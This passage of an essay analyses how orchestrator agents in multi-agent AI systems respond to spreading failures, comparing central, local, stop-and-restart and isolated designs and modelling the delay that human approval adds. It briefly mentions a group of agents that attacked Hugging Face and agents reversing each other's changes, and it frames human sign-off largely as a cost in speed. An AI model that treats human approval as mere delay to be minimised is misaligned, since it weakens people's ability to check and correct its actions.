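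The formula has no term for time, however, so it does not show whether headquarters would respond before a failure spread. Separately, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that a local decision-maker can react sooner when milliseconds matter, and that vehicles on Mars must act on their own because signals from Earth take minutes. They also think local decisions may be better in turbulent periods. They expect such exceptions to make up a shrinking share of the economy, but even a small share could include most of the emergencies that worried Perrow.

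Knowledge can also flow from the center to the workers. Goldfarb points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that headquarters, too, has knowledge that is hard to explain, such as how to run a supply chain or a marketing campaign. AI could give this knowledge to the owner of a single restaurant, who would then depend less on headquarters. Similarly, a company could give each worker agent a copy of everything the center knows about how the system works. The worker could then act at once and with more understanding, but it would still need to find out what the other workers were doing at that moment.

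### How an orchestrator changes its plan

Microsoft's Magentic-One (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of an orchestrator that replans. It keeps two written records. The "task ledger" lists known facts, facts to look up or work out, educated guesses and a plan. In the "progress ledger", the orchestrator records after each step whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what that agent should do.

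The orchestrator also counts steps on which the team repeats itself or makes no progress. In the experiments, when the count exceeded two, it considered what had gone wrong, updated the facts and guesses, and wrote a new plan. All the agents then cleared their memories and started again from that plan. This kept old misunderstandings from lingering but also erased details not recorded in the ledger.

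When Fourney and colleagues replaced this orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which agent should act next, performance fell by 31%. The simpler version had no ledgers, made no plan and gave no explicit instructions, so the drop does not measure the value of replanning alone. The experiment also used models much weaker than today's.

Waiting for repeated failures is slow. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces POrchestra, a system in which a worker can pause at any point and ask the orchestrator for a different task, more information, another tool or more time. The orchestrator can grant the request or stop the worker. If it grants the request, the worker continues with its memory intact.

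Feng and colleagues show why the worker's ability to interrupt matters. Suppose an orchestrator can change instructions only after a worker finishes a job of at least 20 steps, and a problem is equally likely to arise at any step. If the orchestrator must respond within two steps for the correction to help, it will respond in time in at most 2/20, or 10%, of cases. Shorter jobs would improve the odds but would repeatedly break up the worker's reasoning.

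In one experiment, researchers took away a worker's access to a tool at random moments. With POrchestra, the team recovered in 92% of cases, and the orchestrator responded after an average of 1.67 steps. An orchestrator that checked at fixed intervals did better the more often it checked, but frequent checks cost more and could interrupt the work so much that the team completed fewer tasks overall.

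A worker can ask for help only once it realizes it needs help. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a worker had to find Greenland's 2020 population as Wikipedia listed it on January 1, 2021. It searched or read pages 26 times before it asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code and explained how to retrieve the old version, and the worker found the figure on its next attempt. Most of the delay came before the orchestrator knew of any problem.

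A company with many agents also has to decide which messages to read first. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) describes tests at the software company SAP with up to 200 simulated agents. An added program ranked events by urgency and merged reports about the same problem. Urgent tasks spent 14% to 75% less time in the queue, and with 200 agents, the completeness of answers to related events rose by over 20 percentage points. An orchestrator that merged the three reports in the database example would have a better chance of detecting that they were inconsistent.

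The SAP system could switch to an urgent task only at set points, such as after an agent returned its result, so an emergency might still have to wait. It also did worse with 200 agents than with fewer than ten, possibly because the right agent was harder to find. Dhanyamraju and colleagues do not claim it is ready for real companies.

Other systems can stop work already under way. The orchestrator in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) stops waiting for progress after a time limit and can cancel assignments that are no longer needed. But replanning cannot undo completed actions. In *FRAMEWORKERS* (2026), which describes agents that produce videos, it can change only the steps that haven't been carried out yet. Changing the remaining steps is usually enough to fix an unfinished video, but not to reverse a payment or restore a deleted file.

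### Response delay and doubling time

What matters in an emergency is how fast the center responds compared with how fast the failure spreads. Suppose one worker is affected at first and the number doubles every *d* seconds. If the response delay is *T* seconds, the number affected by the time the correction takes effect is about

2^(*T*/*d*)

until there are no more workers to affect. Only the ratio of *T* to *d* matters. If faster chips make the workers spread a failure twice as fast and also let the center respond twice as fast, the damage is the same as before.

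This example, with invented figures, shows how much the structure of the center can matter. A company has 1,000 worker agents, and a failure among them doubles every 10 seconds. Each worker sends a 500-token report. A manager agent reads 5,000 tokens a second and then needs 5 seconds to think and write its own report or order. Messages arrive instantly, and a correct order works at once.

If one manager reads everything, it must read 500,000 tokens, which takes 100 seconds. Another 5 seconds of thought brings the delay to 105 seconds. The failure reaches all 1,000 workers just before the manager finishes reading.

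The company could instead arrange managers in a tree. A hundred managers each read the reports of ten workers and write a 500-token summary. Ten managers above them each read and condense ten of these summaries, and one manager at the top reads the ten that result. Each level needs one second to read and five to think, so the order goes out after 18 seconds, when the failure has reached three or four workers.

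The company might also want to try the order on a few workers before sending it to everyone. If it watches them for 20 seconds, the delay rises to 38 seconds and the damage rises to about 14 workers.

| Response | Delay | Workers affected | Tokens the top manager reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager reads every report | 105 seconds | All 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Three-level tree | 18 seconds | 3 to 4 | 5,000 |
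| Three-level tree with a trial | 38 seconds | About 14 | 5,000 |

The tree is fast because its managers read in parallel, as in Radner's model of a firm. But the top manager reads only 1% as much text as the workers wrote.

Faster reading can remove this trade-off. If managers could read 50,000 tokens a second and the failure spread no faster than before, a single manager could read all the reports and decide within 15 seconds. The tree would take slightly longer, because its managers would still have to think three times in a row. This supports Patel's case, since the center would have both speed and a full view. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite models that can take in up to about a million tokens at once, so all the reports would fit, though a model may still overlook details in a text that long. However, with ten times as many workers, the single manager would again need 105 seconds.

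A trial is harder to speed up than reading or thinking. If the managers in the tree read and thought ten times faster, they would need 1.8 seconds, but the trial would still take 20 seconds. The failure would reach four or five workers. If the failure also spread ten times faster and the trial took as long as before, the failure would reach every worker before the trial ended. Some trials get shorter when agents work faster, but a trial that depends on a server restarting or a customer replying may not.

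The tradeoff between speed and a full view matters little when failures spread slowly. The group of agents that attacked Hugging Face doubled in about six hours, judging by its early growth. At that rate, the group would grow very little in the 105 seconds a single manager would take to read everything, so the company could choose to have one manager see it all.

The formula also leaves out failures that do not spread by doubling. The faulty policy at Google Cloud reached every region within seconds, so even the tree would have been too late to prevent the crash and could only have helped with the repair.

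### What speed cannot supply

A fast center still depends on what its workers report. According to *AgentX* (2025), the agents in Magentic-One pass on their reflections on what a tool returned, not everything they have read. This saves space, but an agent may leave out information that it does not recognize as important. Feng and colleagues removed one part of the workers' messages at a time and found that success fell most without the evidence, meaning the tool results that supported a request. The orchestrator then had only the worker's own account of the problem.

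In the tree of 1,000 workers, each manager keeps a tenth of what it reads. If the managers chose details at random, a detail from one worker would have a 1% chance of reaching the top. About 90% of pairs of workers are in different main branches, and details from two such workers would both reach the top only once in 10,000 cases. Good managers do much better than chance because they pass on what looks important. But before a system accident, the decisive details often look harmless, as the three reports did in the database example.

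Even complete reports leave out whatever nobody measured, as at Three Mile Island. The center also needs a model of how the parts affect each other. Telukunta and colleagues cite a 1970s result by Roger Conant and Ashby that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of it. For example, an orchestrator whose model omits the fact that applications resend failed queries will underestimate how quickly an overload grows.

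Speed also makes a wrong order more dangerous. *SemaClaw* warns that an orchestrator's mistakes reach all its workers before anyone can detect them. Giving each worker a separate context window limits how far one worker's confusion spreads, but does not protect the workers from a mistaken instruction they all receive. In Patel's company the danger would be greater, because the workers would be copies of the mind that gave the order and might see nothing wrong with it.

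Patel sees a similar problem with a firm that plans everything internally. He argues that its planning may drift from reality without a slower but unbiased outside check, such as profits and losses. In an emergency, testing an order on a few workers provides such a check, because it shows what the order does and not only what the center expects.

With the invented figures, a trial in the tree lets the failure reach about 10 more workers, 14 instead of three or four. Without a trial, the company might send a ruinous order that disables all 1,000. Skipping the trial is therefore better only if the chance of a ruinous order is below about 1%. If a wrong order would do no harm, the company should send it at once and try something else if it fails.

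### Whether better models need less information

Defenders of central control can reply that a better model will diagnose failures from fewer clues. An experienced doctor can recognize an illness from two symptoms when a student would need ten tests. A capable orchestrator could add up the servers and the traffic in the three database reports and detect the overload. It might also draw on many earlier outages in which programs sent their queries again, and request the one reading it lacked from the right agent.

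This reply is convincing for familiar kinds of failure. A model trained on thousands of accident reports would probably be better at diagnosing many of the accidents that confuse tired people in a control room.

No model can distinguish between two causes that produce the same reports. Suppose past experience makes one cause 70% likely and the other 30%, and each needs a different repair. A perfect reasoner would choose the repair for the likelier cause and be wrong 30% of the time. To do better, it needs another measurement or a trial, both of which take time. A good model can choose the most informative measurement, but only from those that the installed instruments can make.

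Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that models do worst on rare cases, for which they have little data, and that in medicine these are the cases where mistakes matter most. They expect people's advantage on rare cases to shrink, but they add that machines increase the number of situations a decision-maker has to consider. If the workers improve along with the orchestrator, they may find new ways to affect each other as fast as the orchestrator learns the old ones.

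POrchestra's recovery rate of 92% is encouraging, but losing a tool is a simple failure that the worker can usually notice and describe. The remaining 8% counts failed recoveries, so it doesn't measure the risk that an order will make things worse for everybody.

A company could estimate how often its orchestrator's first order after a fault would be ruinous by planting faults in a copy of its system. It would need about 300 tests with no ruinous orders to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. Such tests would cost much less for agents than for a nuclear plant because software can be copied. But the result would apply only to faults like the planted ones, and the company would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model.

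### Four ways to run the database

In Vaccaro's version of the database example on SiliconANGLE, the outage takes two minutes, from 2:17 to 2:19 a.m. The agents respond before the engineer on call has finished reading the first alert. With the figures used earlier, the company ends up with five servers that can each answer 1,000 queries a second, while 6,000 arrive every second. Suppose the servers crash after 30 seconds at this load, and a removed server takes a minute to bring back.

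If only the orchestrator has authority, every agent must get its approval before changing anything. When the cost agent and the routing agent send requests at the same time, the orchestrator takes about 5 seconds to decide and grants only one, which prevents the overload. Fast central control therefore works very well for three agents, provided the orchestrator has the information that both requests affect the load.

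Central replanning becomes harder with more agents. At 5 seconds per request, one orchestrator can handle 12 requests a minute, but 1,000 agents that each ask once an hour send almost 17, so the queue keeps growing. The company could run several copies of the orchestrator, but two copies might each grant one of two conflicting requests at the same moment. To prevent this, the copies could first check a shared record like the task ledger in *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), which shows each task's owner and progress. They would then have to take turns changing the record, so some of the waiting would return.

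If the agents have only local authority, they react within a second or two. The routing agent sees queries timing out and sends its 2,400 queries a second back to the neighbouring system, which becomes overloaded again. The capacity agent responds to the same database overload by adding four servers. The database now has nine servers and 3,600 queries a second, a load of 40%, so the cost agent starts removing servers again. Vaccaro warns that an agent often cannot tell whether another agent's change was a decision or a mistake, and that agents may keep reversing each other's work.

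**Any agent can call a stop, and the orchestrator decides when to restart.** An agent that sees queries timing out may freeze all changes and make the database turn away work that can wait, such as overnight reports. At five servers, the 80% rule allows 4,000 queries a second, so the database turns away 2,000 a second and the servers stay up. The orchestrator then reads the agents' reports, brings back three servers and lets the remaining queries in. If this takes 65 seconds, about 130,000 queries are delayed or fail, but the rest get an answer.

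This works only because the company has decided in advance which queries can wait. Freezing the agents without turning queries away would leave the servers at 120% load, and they would still crash. False alarms are another problem. If each of 1,000 agents raised one a year, there would be almost three a day, so an agent should normally be able to stop only its own part of the system.

**Isolated units.** The database and its neighbour each have their own servers, agents and traffic, and the routing agent cannot move queries between them. The cost agent removes its three servers, the load rises to 72%, and nothing goes wrong. But the neighbour is still overloaded. To serve its extra 2,400 queries a second within the 80% rule, the company has to buy it three more servers, as many as the cost agent removed.

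| Design | What happens to the database | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Central only | The orchestrator refuses one of the two changes | Changes wait in a queue, and a wrong order reaches every agent |
| Local only | The agents respond quickly but undo each other's changes | No agent considers the combined effect |
| Local stop, central restart | The servers stay up, but some queries wait | It needs a safe state and few false alarms |
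| Isolated units | The two changes cannot clash | Each unit needs its own spare servers |

The best design for this database is probably to let agents stop work and let the orchestrator restart it, because many of the queries can wait. Isolation is better if extra servers are cheap or if no query can wait. The company can also combine the two designs, so that an agent can stop its own unit while the others keep running. The company should still change the units one at a time, so that a bad instruction does not reach them all at once.

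The power to stop also makes a central planner more useful, because the planner no longer needs to be fast. In the example with 1,000 workers, suppose the workers can halt the spread within 2 seconds, without needing to understand the failure. Hardly any failures will have had time to reach a second worker. A single manager can then take 105 seconds to read every report in full, and another 20 to try out its order, without the failure spreading.

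This does not help if nobody notices the failure, or if workers notice it only after many steps, as the worker looking for Greenland's population did. It also fails when stopping is dangerous, in which case the center's speed matters again.

### What human approval does to the delay

If a person must approve each new plan, the approval time adds to the response delay. An extra *A* seconds multiplies the damage by 2^(*A*/*d*), until the failure has reached everything. With a doubling time of 10 seconds, taking one minute to approve the order from the three-level tree multiplies the damage by 64, so the failure reaches about 220 workers instead of three or four. If approval takes two minutes, the failure reaches all of them.

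A company can also use the formula to work out how much time the person has. If it can accept 100 affected workers, the whole response can take up to 66 seconds. The tree uses 18 seconds, which leaves 48 for the person. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would read about 200 words in that time. The 5,000 tokens that the top manager reads in one second would take this person about 15 minutes.

The person will therefore have to rely on a summary from the orchestrator that proposed the plan. If the summary leaves out what the orchestrator overlooked, approval adds delay but hardly any protection. A person with independent information can add much more protection. For example, staff at Google's UK data center could tell that the power was out when the controllers could not detect it.

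Waiting for approval does little harm when a failure spreads slowly. If the number of affected workers doubles every six hours, a one-minute wait increases the damage by about 0.2%. Waiting also matters little when the agents do nothing harmful in the meantime, as in much office work. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), an orchestrator that works with a user on tasks like these returns to planning when something goes wrong and asks the user to approve the new plan.

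The person can also decide in advance. *Clarus* (2026) describes a research project in which an auditing agent scored a piece of work at zero because its sources were unreliable. The system repaired the plan without asking anyone, since the user had chosen automatic approval before the project started. This removes the wait, but the user has to approve the repair without knowing what it will be. Like Perrow's procedures manual, advance approval depends on how well someone guessed what might go wrong.

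When agents can safely stop a fast failure, the company can let them do so without approval and require a person's approval only for the restart. The minute the person takes then lengthens the interruption but does not let the failure spread. The pause also leaves time for the person to question the plan and for a trial whose result they can check. The company might still let the orchestrator restart low-risk work by itself, because people who must approve dozens of restarts a day may stop reviewing them carefully.

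To choose between these arrangements, a company needs to estimate how fast its failures spread. It can plant a fault in a copy of the system and count the affected agents every few seconds. The estimate will be too low if a real failure spreads through a connection that the copy doesn't have.
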